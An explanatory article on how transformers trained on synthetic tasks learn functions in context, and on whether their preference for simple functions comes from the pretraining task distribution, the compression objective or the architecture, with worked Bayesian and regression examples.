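# Simplicity preferences of transformers that learn functions from their prompts

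## How a transformer is trained to learn functions from its prompt

In-context learning is a neural network's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models do this routinely. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", they continue with "dog", although the prompt never mentions translation. Most of these models are transformers, networks that read a sequence and predict what comes next by combining information from earlier positions.

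Many functions fit any finite set of examples but differ on other inputs, so predicting the output for a new input means choosing some of these functions over others. Occam's razor is the advice to choose the simplest. Researchers mostly use small artificial tasks to test whether transformers do this in context, by which measure of simplicity, and why. The experimenter chooses all of the data for these tasks. With a model trained on web text, nobody knows exactly which tasks the training data contained, so nobody can separate the effects of the data from those of the architecture.

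### The training loop

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set out the procedure that most later experiments follow. The experimenter first picks a function class, such as all linear functions of 20 inputs. A linear function multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, $f(x)=w^\top x$, so drawing a random function means drawing a vector $w$ of 20 weights. These weights are separate from the network's own weights, written $\theta$ below. Garg and colleagues drew each entry of $w$ from a bell curve centred on zero. The probability distribution over functions is called the pretraining task distribution.

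The experimenter then draws random inputs, computes the function's output on each, and writes the pairs as one sequence:

$$x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_p, f(x_p), x_{p+1}$$

The network has to predict every output from the pairs before it. Because each position in this kind of transformer receives information only from earlier positions, a single pass through the sequence gives all the predictions at once, from the first (no examples at all) to the last ($p$ examples). Training lowers the average squared error over all of them:

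$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p+1}\sum_{i=0}^{p}\big(M_\theta(P^i)-f(x_{i+1})\big)^2\right]$$

Here $P^i$ is the prompt that holds the first $i$ pairs and the next input, $M_\theta(P^i)$ is the network's prediction, and the expectation runs over random functions and random inputs. Garg and colleagues used a network with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, far smaller than a language model. They trained it from scratch, without any text, for 500,000 steps on 64 new prompts per step.

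To save time, training starts with simpler functions and moves on to harder ones. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023), for example, linear functions grow from 5 inputs to 20 over the first 30,000 steps. A trained transformer's preference for simple functions could come from this ordering, but Panwar and colleagues report that longer training without it reaches the same optimum, which makes that explanation less likely, at least for their tasks.

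After training, the experimenter freezes the network and tests it on new functions. The standard score is the error after $k$ examples:

$$\text{loss@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[(M_\theta(P^k)-f(x_{k+1}))^2\big]$$

Researchers plot the network's prediction error against $k$, the number of examples in the prompt. For noiseless linear functions of 20 inputs, 20 examples determine the weight vector completely. The interesting part of the curve is where $k$ is below 20, because infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples there and the network's prediction must depend on something besides the examples.

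The trained network must compute its answers from the prompt instead of retrieving them from memory. Every training step uses fresh functions, and the test functions are also new, so the network has no stored answers to retrieve. Storing the weight vectors from training and looking up the nearest one would not explain its accuracy either. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would leave an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The trained network's error was below 0.001 after 40 examples.

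### The ideal target: the posterior mean

Before asking what a trained transformer prefers, it helps to know what a perfect one would output. Fix a prompt $P$ that ends in a query $x$. Several functions may still be possible, and Bayes' rule gives each a posterior probability, proportional to its probability in the pretraining task distribution times the probability it assigns to the examples. For any number $a$ that the network might output, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

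$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-a)^2\mid P\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid P\big)+\big(a-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid P]\big)^2$$

The variance does not depend on $a$, and the other term is zero when $a$ equals the mean. The training loss averages these errors over prompts, so a network flexible enough to give each prompt its own answer does best by outputting the mean for each one. This is the posterior mean predictor, which averages the outputs of all the candidate functions, weighting each function by its probability given the context.

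Experiments on Markov chains and grammars use sequences of symbols, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct symbol. The ideal target under this loss is the whole posterior distribution over the next symbol, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) proves. Because the proof holds for any architecture, it does not show whether a given architecture can represent or learn the target, which has to be tested by experiment. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) trained transformers on data sampled from a chosen prior and got close approximations to the exact Bayesian predictions. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a pretrained transformer with the exact Bayes estimator in a case simple enough to compute, and found that the gap between them was small relative to the exact estimator's own excess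 error.

The ideal predictor has no preference for simple functions beyond what the task distribution already contains. For example, suppose that pretraining draws equally often from only two functions of three bits, "copy the first bit" and "output 1 only if all three bits are 1" (AND). The context is 111 → 1, 011 → 0, 000 → 0, which both functions fit. On the query 110, copying gives 1 and AND gives 0, so the posterior mean is 0.5. If copying had been three times as common as AND in pretraining, the posterior mean would be 0.75.

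That distribution can still favour simple functions in a way that is easy to miss. When training mixes several function classes, Panwar and colleagues show that the ideal prediction is a weighted average of the ideal predictions for each class,

$$M(P)=\sum_i \beta_i\,M_i(P),\qquad \beta_i\propto\alpha_i\,p_i(P)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of training prompts from class $i$ and $p_i(P)$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the class gives to the data, averaged over its functions. A large, flexible class spreads its probability over many possible datasets, while a small class concentrates it on few. On data that both can fit, the small class therefore usually gets the higher weight even if the experimenter sampled both classes equally often.

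The posterior mean gives the experiments a baseline. If a transformer matches it, the pretraining tasks and the loss are enough to explain the transformer's preferences. A systematic departure must have another cause, such as the architecture, the optimiser or too little training. Bayes' rule gives no answer for prompts that the training distribution could never produce, so the transformer's behaviour on those prompts must also have another cause.

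### Reading a preference off a black box

In these experiments, a "preference" is only a regularity in a model's predictions. The direct way to find one is to give the model examples that two functions fit equally well, then query an input on which the functions disagree. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to OpenAI's GPT-4 with strings of at least five bits. The simple function copied the first bit, the complex one took the majority of three other bits, and the examples included only strings on which the two agree. A control used examples that only the majority function explained. This control is essential because a model that cannot compute a majority would otherwise appear to prefer simplicity.

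The same design works for regression. Deora and colleagues drew half of their linear functions from those that use only the first $d/2$ of the $d$ inputs. When there are at least $d/2$ but fewer than $d$ examples, a weight vector that uses only the first half of the inputs fits the data exactly, and so does another that uses all of them. The two vectors generally give different predictions on a new input.

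A single query gives one number. For linear functions it is possible to recover much more, with a method from Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. The experimenter keeps the context fixed, appends one new input $x'_j$ after another, records each prediction $\hat y_j$, and then finds the weight vector that best reproduces the predictions:

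$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\sum_j\big(\hat y_j-w^\top x'_j\big)^2$$

This $\hat w$ is the implied weight vector, which the experimenter can compare with the vector any textbook method computes from the same examples. Panwar and colleagues use $2d$ queries, which is 40 when the function has 20 inputs. For functions built from sine waves, they instead apply a Fourier transform to the predictions to obtain implied frequencies.

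The fit returns a vector even if the network's predictions are not linear in the query. In that case, the vector describes only the nearest linear function. Garg and colleagues tested linearity by moving a query along a random line. Predictions stayed close to a linear function while the query's length was typical of the training inputs, but degraded for longer queries, so the queries used in the fit should come from the training distribution.

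The weights implied by a model's predictions can also mislead because they may reflect an average over several functions. Suppose a linear function of two inputs has a single example, $x=(1,1)$ with output 2. The weight vectors $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ all fit. If the implied weights are $(1,1)$, the network may favour small, evenly spread weights. It may instead be a posterior mean predictor that assigns equal probability to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ and none to any other function, including $(1,1)$. Further contexts are needed to determine which distribution over functions produced the average. In this Bayesian interpretation, a model's in-context prior is the distribution that best accounts for its predictions across contexts, and it may differ from the pretraining task distribution.

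### What counts as simple

The experiments use six measures of simplicity, which apply to different kinds of function.

- Weight norm is the sum of the squared weights of a linear function, so that small weights count as simple.
- The number of relevant inputs is how many inputs can affect the output at all.
- Highest frequency, for a function written as a sum of sine and cosine waves, is the frequency of the fastest wave in the sum.
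- Average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change a Boolean function's output, averaged over all inputs. (Some papers divide it by the length of the string.)
- Markov order is the number of preceding symbols on which the probabilities of the next symbol depend; with three symbols, a chain of order 1 has 6 free probabilities and a chain of order 3 has 54.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down, and in the two-part form that *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) adopts, it counts the bits for the function plus the bits for the data once the function is known.

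These measures can conflict, even on functions small enough to check by hand. The following values use the definitions of sensitivity and relevant inputs from *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022).

| Function | Average sensitivity | Relevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AND of three bits | 0.75 | 3 |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1 |
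| Majority of three bits | 1.5 | 3 |
| XOR of two bits (1 if they differ) | 2 | 2 |

AND has the lowest sensitivity because it is nearly constant. It outputs 0 on seven of the eight inputs, so most single-bit flips don't change its output. Three flips change the output at 111, and one does at each of 110, 101 and 011, which gives an average of 6/8 = 0.75. But when the functions are ranked by number of relevant inputs, AND ties with majority as the most complex of the four, and XOR moves from most complex to second simplest.

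The choice of test functions therefore determines what an experiment can show. Copying is simpler than majority on both measures, so a model that picks copying, as in the GPT-4 test, could be following either preference. Testing copying against AND would distinguish the two preferences. In the toy context above, a preference for few relevant inputs predicts 1 on the query 110, and a preference for low sensitivity predicts 0.

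Description length ranks functions in yet another order, which depends on the language used to describe them. Parity, which reports whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, has a very short program for strings of any length. But flipping any bit changes its output, so its average sensitivity on 40 bits is 40, the maximum. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that functions of low sensitivity have short programs, but the converse does not always hold.

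### Preferences in context and preferences in weight training

"Transformers prefer simple functions" can mean two different things. The first is that a trained network with frozen weights, given a context that several functions fit, predicts what the simplest of them would. The second is that a network trained by gradient descent on data from a single function tends to end up with a simple function, or finds simple functions faster. In this second setting, which involves no in-context learning, Bhattamishra and colleagues found a bias towards functions with low sensitivity, and *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that a similar bias can keep transformers from learning the true function when the inputs are noisy.

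*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers that learned ambiguous data in their weights with transformers that received the same data in context. Each stimulus had two features. AX and AW had one label, BW had another, and the networks were tested on BX, a combination they had not seen. A rule that uses only the first feature gives BX the same label as BW. Similarity to the examples doesn't favor either label, since BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. Networks that had learned the data in their weights always followed the rule. Networks that received the data in context split evenly between the two labels, as expected if they compared BX with the examples.

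The in-context part of that result depends on the pretraining. The few-shot sequences always ended in a query whose class had already appeared in the context, so they did not train the network to classify a new combination like BX. When Chan and colleagues pretrained on sequences that required the rule, the network applied it in context as well. Deora and colleagues later found that networks pretrained on a mixture of simple and complex tasks follow the simpler hypothesis in context.

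The two kinds of preference can also interact, because gradient training has to find the in-context predictor. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models this by giving each candidate predictor $Q$ a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^\beta}$, where $K(Q)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $Q$ and $\beta$ is a constant for the architecture. $K(Q)$ measures the complexity of the whole procedure that turns contexts into predictions, and a short procedure need not favour simple functions. Least squares, for example, can be written in one line, but on a short context it will spread weight over all 20 inputs even when three would be enough.

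## Next-token training as data compression

The loss that trains an in-context learner also measures how well the network compresses data. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) use this equivalence to argue that next-token training makes a network fit simple models to its context. If the argument held for every collection of training tasks, the training objective would itself add a preference for simplicity. That would conflict with the Bayesian baseline, in which every preference comes from the pretraining task distribution.

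### From a two-part code to the training loss

For a dataset $D$ and a probability model $p$, the two-part description length is

$$K(p)-\log_2 p(D)$$

where $K$ is again the length of the shortest program. The second term comes from arithmetic coding, a standard technique that needs about $-\log_2 p(d)$ bits for an item to which the model gives probability $p(d)$, so a good model makes the data cheap. A learner that minimised this sum would follow Occam's razor literally, because it would choose a longer program only if the program saved more bits on the data than it cost. Nobody can build this learner, since no algorithm computes $K(p)$ in general.

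Minimising the total code length favours simple models mainly when data are scarce. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* splits the expected number of bits a model requires into a fixed number for the model itself and a number of wasted bits that grows in proportion to the data. Suppose a crude model takes 10 bits to write down and wastes half a bit per example, while an exact model takes 60 bits and wastes none. The crude model gives the shorter code until there are 100 examples, after which the exact model does.

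Prequential coding avoids writing the model down. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on a learning algorithm $T$. The sender encodes the first item using whatever $T$ predicts before it has any data. The receiver decodes the item, and both of them run $T$ on it, which gives them the same model for the second item. They continue like this to the end. The receiver can then run $T$ on the complete dataset to get the final model, which nobody ever transmitted. The prequential code length is the sum of the bits for each item:

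$$L_{\text{preq}}(D;T)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}-\log_2 p_{T(D_{1:i})}(d_{i+1})$$

Here $T(D_{1:i})$ is the model that $T$ fits to the first $i$ items. The method suits neural networks. According to *Rethinking Description Length*, Blier and Ollivier found in 2018 that a prequential code based on networks trained by gradient descent was shorter than both a two-part code and a variational code, which describes the weights only approximately.

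Suppose the label of each three-bit string is a copy of its first bit. Both parties already know the strings, so only the eight labels need encoding. Learner A assumes that the label copies one of the three bits and initially assigns equal probability to each. Learner B initially assigns equal probability to all 256 Boolean functions of three bits.

| String | Label | Bits with learner A | Bits with learner B |
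|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the other six | copy of the first bit | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 1.58 | 8 |

With learner A, the first label has probability 2/3, because two of the three candidates output 1 on 110, so it takes $\log_2(3/2)=0.58$ bits to encode. One of the two remaining candidates outputs 1 on 101, so the second label takes one bit. Only one candidate is then left, and the other labels take no bits. Learner B gives even odds on every string it has not yet seen, so every label takes one bit. The code length is the area under the learning curve, so a learner that generalises from fewer examples produces a shorter code.

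In a transformer, a forward pass takes the place of $T$. The network's weights $\phi$ define the learning algorithm, and its activations after reading the context serve as the fitted model. Write $F_\phi(d_t\mid D_{1:t-1})$ for the probability that the network gives to the next item. Its summed next-token loss is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}-\log_2 F_\phi(d_t\mid D_{1:t-1})=L_{\text{preq}}(D;T_\phi)$$

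The two sides match term by term. Regression also requires treating the prediction $\hat y$ as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance $\sigma^2$. Encoding $y$ to a given precision then takes $(y-\hat y)^2/(2\sigma^2\ln 2)$ bits plus a constant, so a lower squared error again means a shorter code.

Training sums this loss over many datasets from different tasks. Memorising one dataset does not shorten the code for the others, so gradient descent has to find weights that let the transformer learn quickly across all of them.

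### From short codes to simple functions

The minimum description length principle links compression to simplicity by defining the best explanation of a dataset as the one with the shortest total description, the two-part sum $K(p)-\log_2 p(D)$. The true generating process compresses a large dataset best, so a learner that compresses new data well has probably fitted a model close to that process, with a low value of this sum. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-token training jointly minimises training error and model complexity. They acknowledge that the trained network is not identical to the ideal Occam learner, because it minimises the prequential code length rather than the two-part sum.

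The loss has no term for the complexity of the fitted function. A code gets shorter when the learner gives high probability to the labels that occur, and the training tasks determine those labels. Suppose that 90% of the training tasks are the parity of three bits (1 if the number of ones is odd) and 10% copy the first bit. The context is 000 → 0, 011 → 0, 100 → 1, 111 → 1, which fits both functions. On the query 110, parity gives 0 and copying gives 1. A learner that puts probability 0.9 on the parity answer needs 0.47 bits on average for this label, while one that puts 0.9 on the copying answer needs 3.0 bits. Parity depends on more inputs than copying and has an average sensitivity of 3, against 1 for copying, so the loss here favours the function that is more complex by both measures.

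The cost of describing the learner is also missing from the loss. A learner with the dataset built in would compress it to zero bits, so the prequential code length alone cannot be an upper limit on the data's complexity. The correct inequality, which Elmoznino and colleagues derive in an appendix, is

$$L_{\text{preq}}(D;T)+K(T)\ge K(D)$$

They note that $K(T)$ is close to zero when the learner is a short program such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. Their trained transformer is not obviously a short program, since the dimensions they give imply over two million weights.

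They answer that a learner trained on many tasks cannot do well by memorising a single dataset. So for a collection of tasks they claim a weaker bound, in which the code length exceeds the sum of $K(D^i\mid T)$, the complexity of each dataset given the learner. This deals with memorised datasets, but the learner can still contain any amount of knowledge about what the tasks have in common, and the bound counts as simple whatever that knowledge makes it possible to encode in few bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* acknowledges in a footnote that the description length of a model depends on the learning algorithm, which can have arbitrary prior knowledge built in.

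In a synthetic experiment, $K(T)$ may be modest, because a short script could regenerate the tasks, repeat the training and output the same weights. But that script would contain the task distribution, so "simple" would again mean simple relative to the training tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest adding a further layer of training to minimise the complexity of the learner itself, which ordinary next-token training does not do.

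### The compression account and the Bayesian one

When a learner follows Bayes' rule, the probabilities it assigns to successive observations multiply to give the marginal likelihood of the whole dataset, so its prequential code length is the negative logarithm of that likelihood. In the three-bit example, learner A's total of 1.58 bits is $\log_2 3$, the number of bits needed to identify one of three equally likely functions. Since the Bayesian predictor also minimises the average cross-entropy loss, the compression and Bayesian accounts predict the same behaviour from a perfectly trained network. *Rethinking Description Length* proposes using TabPFN, a transformer pretrained for tabular data, to approximate the code of a Bayesian mixture.

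Elmoznino and colleagues nevertheless argue that the compression account is more general than the Bayesian one. It does not require a well-defined distribution over tasks or a trained learner that behaves as if it had a prior. A Bayesian explanation, they say, also relies on unspecified components, including the untrained network's initial prior and the approximate inference that updates it during training. If a network succeeds on tasks far outside its training distribution, a Bayesian can always say that the initial prior must have had the right structure, but that would explain any result. On the compression account, one can look for a property of the learner that explains the success, such as an architecture that is good at recombining familiar parts.

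Their other evidence is an earlier finding that transformers trained on enough different tasks act as if their prior were broader than the set of training tasks. They suggest that such a network may lack the capacity to store a complicated prior and may learn a simpler approximation instead.

This reply is only partly convincing. "The network lacked capacity" is about as easy to say after the fact as "the prior had the right structure". The Bayesian account also gives a number for an ambiguous query once the experimenter has fixed the task distribution (0.9 for parity in the example above), while the compression account gives none until someone specifies the learner. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, starts from the assumption that a well-trained sequence model outputs the Bayesian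 prediction.

### Predicting unseen points against fitting seen ones

To test whether the objective matters, Elmoznino and colleagues trained a transformer in two ways. The query is a new input in the standard version, but in the control it is an input that already appeared in the context with its label, so the loss rewards only a good fit to known data. The architecture, loss function and training procedure are otherwise the same.

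An ordinary transformer could solve the control task by finding the query in the context and copying its label. The researchers blocked this shortcut with a bottleneck. A four-layer transformer compresses the context into a vector of 128 numbers, and a separate small network predicts the label from this vector and the query alone.

They trained on 10,000 tasks with 1,000 points each and tested on 100 new tasks, using three families of functions:

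- Linear regression with three inputs, where the weights and the intercept come from a standard bell curve and the noise has variance 0.04.
- Sums of three sine waves, whose frequencies are the same in every task and whose amplitudes vary.
- Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The hidden function is a code of eight digits, each with six possible values. The input is a random guess, and the label consists of two counts: how many digits are correct in value and position, and how many are correct in value regardless of position.

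With short contexts, the network trained on unseen points had the lower error on new points in all three families. The gap was small for linear regression and larger for sine waves and Mastermind, and it disappeared at long contexts. It also widened in the sine-wave tasks when the researchers raised the number of inputs. These results fit the two-part picture, in which the length of the model's description matters less as data accumulate. They would also be expected of any learner practiced in predicting from few examples.

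To see the fitted functions more directly, the researchers replaced the small prediction network with a fixed polynomial formula, so the bottleneck vector had to contain the polynomial's coefficients. The training tasks were noisy straight lines in one run and noisy cubics in another, but the vector had room for much higher degrees. With 15 points in the context, the network trained on seen points used high-degree terms to follow the noise, while the network trained on unseen points fitted smoother curves that stayed closer to the true function.

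This is probably the best evidence of simplicity in the experiments, but the Bayesian account explains it equally well. No training task contained a high-degree term, so a posterior mean predictor would not use one either. If every task had consisted of a single seventh-degree term, the same training would presumably have taught the network to use degree seven and ignore the lower ones. The comparison does show that the objective matters, because the control network had the same architecture and training tasks but overfitted.

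The researchers also used hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and determines the probabilities of the next symbol. This comparison is less informative because the task had to be changed. A network trained only to fit symbols it has already seen can't learn how one symbol follows another, so the researchers turned each sequence into pairs of a time and a symbol. The control network and SGD failed at every context length, but this may be unrelated to complexity, since both had to predict a later symbol after training only to fit the earlier ones.

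A second variant on the same data kept next-token prediction but computed the loss only on the second half of each sequence. Elmoznino and colleagues expected this to weaken the push towards simple models. The networks did worse on short contexts, but the difference was not statistically significant beyond 100 symbols, half the maximum length. The most likely explanation is that these networks were not trained to predict from short contexts.

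### Where the trained learners fall short

Elmoznino and colleagues also compared in-context learning with a five-layer network trained from scratch with SGD on each test dataset, using between 20 and 2,000 data points. In-context learning gave lower errors when data were scarce, and adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or early stopping to SGD did not remove this advantage on linear regression. They credit the compression objective, but the comparison favors the transformer, which had already trained on thousands of related tasks, while the SGD network began with random weights. The plotted code lengths omit $K(T)$, the term that accounts for this prior knowledge.

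With enough data, SGD caught up with in-context learning on the regression tasks and overtook it on Mastermind. Mastermind has $6^8=1{,}679{,}616$ possible codes, and the code fully determines the reply to each guess. An ideal learner that kept track of every code still consistent with the replies would need at most $\log_2 6^8\approx 20.7$ bits to encode all the labels together, however many guesses it received. With hundreds of guesses in the context, its error should be close to zero.

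The transformer therefore falls short because it fails to reach the optimum of its own training loss. Elmoznino and colleagues call this underfitting and offer two explanations. The model that a transformer fits in context must be stored in its activations, which are far fewer than the weights available to SGD. The transformer also has only one forward pass to fit the data, while SGD can run as long as necessary.

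How well a network compresses depends on its architecture as well as its training loss. The researchers used the same loss to train transformers with and without the bottleneck and two versions of Mamba, a network that reads a sequence while updating an internal state of fixed size. Only the transformer without the bottleneck did well on Mastermind. The network that SGD overtook had the bottleneck, which may account for part of its shortfall. On hidden Markov models, however, both versions of Mamba beat the transformer without the bottleneck.

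Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues later obtained a better result for transformers on Mastermind in an indirect test. They trained a separate program to choose informative guesses and rewarded it according to the predictions of either a transformer or an exact Bayesian calculation. In the noise-free version of the game, the program did about equally well with either. This suggests that the transformer's predictions were accurate enough for choosing guesses, but it does not show that they matched the exact ones at every context length.

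### GPT-4o and later models on Mastermind

A short average code on the training tasks does not guarantee a short code on a new kind of task. Elmoznino and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, which their main text calls GPT-4. The prompt explained the rules of Mastermind, listed guesses with their replies, and asked for the reply to a new guess. The researchers then recorded the model's probabilities for the possible replies. GPT-4o did far worse than the small transformers trained on Mastermind, and worse than a baseline that ignores the new guess and predicts each reply according to its frequency in the context.

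The result comes from an October 2024 preprint, and two features of the test limit what we can conclude from it about language models in general. The model had to answer with only two digits, so it could not work through the problem in writing. The score was cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and a baseline built on frequencies rarely makes very confident predictions. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues note that large pretrained models are often poorly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities do not match how often they are right. GPT-4o may therefore have used some of the information in the context and still scored worse than the baseline.

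Models that reason before answering do much better on a related test. *MastermindEval* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2025) gave language models guesses and replies that left exactly one possible code. With four positions and six symbols, GPT-4o found the code in 3% of cases and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in 99%. When the models chose their own guesses in a game of the same size, GPT-4o solved 33% and o3-mini 86%. With longer codes, o3-mini solved only 60% of games with six positions and eight symbols and 29% with seven positions and nine symbols.

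Further training can also improve performance on an unfamiliar game. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on five games other than Mastermind, giving it three attempts at each puzzle and rewarding every successful attempt. Its success rate on the third attempt at Mastermind rose from 27% to 59%. Training on the same games with a reward for single attempts instead lowered that rate from 27% to 21%. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2's average score on Mastermind and a maze task.

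Both studies count solved puzzles and do not measure code lengths, so neither repeats the 2024 test on a newer model. Lin and colleagues also used Wordle for training, in which the player finds a hidden word from feedback on each guess, so Mastermind was new to the model but not a completely new kind of task.

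## Linear regression, minimum-norm solutions and ridge regression

Unlike Mastermind, linear functions with normally distributed weights have a short formula for the exact Bayesian prediction on any prompt. Researchers can therefore compare a trained transformer's predictions with the ideal ones at any number of examples, including when there are too few to determine the function.

### The ideal predictor for Gaussian weights

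Suppose the experimenter draws each of the $d$ weights from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and adds noise of variance $s$ to every label, so that $y_i=w^\top x_i+\varepsilon_i$. After $k$ examples, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of $w$ by the density of the labels given $w$. Both densities are Gaussian, so the negative logarithm of their product is a sum of squares:

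$$-\log p(w\mid\text{context})=\frac{1}{2s}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(y_i-w^\top x_i\big)^2+\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

Multiplying by $2s$ turns the right-hand side into the squared error on the examples plus $s\lVert w\rVert^2$, up to a constant. Ridge regression with penalty $s$ minimises exactly this sum. Since the expression is quadratic in $w$, the posterior distribution is Gaussian too, and a Gaussian has its mean at its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives the peak:

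$$\hat w=\big(X^\top X+sI\big)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the context, $y$ is the column of their labels and $I$ is the identity matrix. A prediction $w^\top x$ is linear in $w$, so the average prediction of all candidate functions equals $\hat w^\top x$. The posterior mean predictor is therefore ridge regression with penalty $s$. If the weights have variance $\tau^2$ instead of 1, the penalty becomes $s/\tau^2$.

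Now suppose that there is no noise and that there are fewer examples than dimensions. We can split $w$ into a part $w_\parallel$ that is a linear combination of the inputs in the context and a part $w_\perp$ that is perpendicular to all of them. The labels depend only on $w_\parallel$ and determine it completely, so they carry no information about $w_\perp$, which keeps its prior mean of zero because perpendicular components of this Gaussian are independent. The posterior mean is therefore $w_\parallel$. By Pythagoras, every vector that fits the examples has squared length $\lVert w_\parallel\rVert^2+\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2$, so $w_\parallel$ is the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution.

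Take a single example with two inputs, $x=(3,4)$ and $y=5$. Every weight vector with $3w_1+4w_2=5$ fits. The minimum-norm solution is a multiple of the input:

$$\hat w=\frac{5}{3^2+4^2}\,(3,4)=(0.6,\,0.8)$$

The minimum-norm solution $(0.6, 0.8)$ has squared length 1, compared with 2.78 for $(5/3, 0)$ and 1.56 for $(0, 1.25)$, which also fit the example. With noise of variance 0.25, the denominator in the ridge solution grows from 25 to 25.25, and the weights shrink to about $(0.594, 0.792)$. These weights predict 4.95 for the example instead of its label, 5, because some of the label may be noise. With noise of variance 25, the weights would halve to $(0.3, 0.4)$.

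The formula also predicts the learning curve. Without noise, $k$ random examples determine the part of $w$ that lies in $k$ of the $d$ dimensions, which on average contains $k/d$ of its squared length. The ideal predictor's error is therefore $1-k/d$, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. In 20 dimensions, the error falls linearly to 0.5 after 10 examples and to zero after 20.

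### How closely trained transformers follow it

Garg and colleagues compared their transformer, trained on noiseless functions of 20 inputs, with three baselines. The first was the minimum-norm least-squares fit, the ideal predictor here. The second averaged the labels of the three examples nearest to the query. The third estimated the weights by averaging $y_ix_i$ over the examples, which converges to the true weights as the number of examples grows if the inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian. The transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares throughout, while the other two baselines did far worse. At 20 examples, where least squares becomes exact, the transformer still had an error of 0.02. Its error fell to 0.0006 at 40 examples.

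A similar average error does not prove that the network makes the same prediction on each prompt, so Garg and colleagues also computed the gradient of the network's output with respect to the query. For a linear function, this gradient is the weight vector. The network's gradient pointed almost exactly along $w_\parallel$ at every number of examples. They also tried queries at right angles to every input in the context, such as $(4,-3)$ in the two-input example. The ideal prediction for these queries is zero, and the network's predictions were close to zero.

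Akyürek and colleagues made a more direct comparison using functions of eight inputs and a 16-layer transformer. They measured the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of several textbook methods, and between their implied weights. For almost any number of examples, the difference from least squares was below 0.01. The transformer matched less closely with nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent, one pass of stochastic gradient descent, and ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

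They then added noise to the labels and varied both the noise variance and the weight variance. For every combination, the ridge penalty that best reproduced the network's predictions was the ideal one, which is the noise variance divided by the weight variance. This is stronger evidence than the noiseless match because the theory predicts a different penalty for each combination.

The network also keeps its penalty when the test data change. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a transformer on noisy labels and tested it on clean ones. It performed about as well as ridge regression and worse than a network trained on clean labels. Garg and colleagues had done the reverse, giving noisy labels to a network trained only on clean ones. Its error rose near 20 examples, as the error of least squares does. Least squares does badly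 on noisy data when the number of examples is close to the number of input variables, because it then has barely enough weights to fit the noise exactly and often needs very large ones to do it. A suitable ridge penalty would prevent this rise in error.

### Where the preference for small weights comes from

In all these experiments, a transformer given an ambiguous context makes roughly the same predictions as the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, or an even shorter one when the labels are noisy. The experimenter introduced this preference by drawing the weights from a bell curve centred on zero, so the results are not evidence that transformers themselves favour simple functions. The density of a weight vector under that distribution is proportional to $e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/2}$, so shorter vectors have higher density before the network has seen any examples. The ridge penalty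 expresses the same prior as a term added to the squared error. In the two-input case, $(0.6,0.8)$ has about 2.4 times the density of $(5/3,0)$.

The result depends on where the bell curve is centred and has little to do with simplicity. If the weights were drawn around $(2,0)$ instead, the ideal predictor would use the fitting vector closest to that point. For the example $x=(3,4)$, $y=5$, this is $(1.88,-0.16)$, whose squared length is 3.56, even though $(0.6,0.8)$ fits equally well and is much shorter. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that their network behaves like the minimum-norm predictor because the training weights came from a Gaussian centred on zero.

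There is a rival explanation that does not involve the prior. Gradient descent on the squared error of the examples repeats the update

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\sum_{i}\big(y_i-w^\top x_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Every update is a combination of the inputs in the context. If the weights start at zero, they never acquire a component at right angles to those inputs, so the process ends at the minimum-norm solution whatever distribution the true weights came from. A transformer that ran gradient descent inside its layers would therefore favour small weights because of the algorithm.

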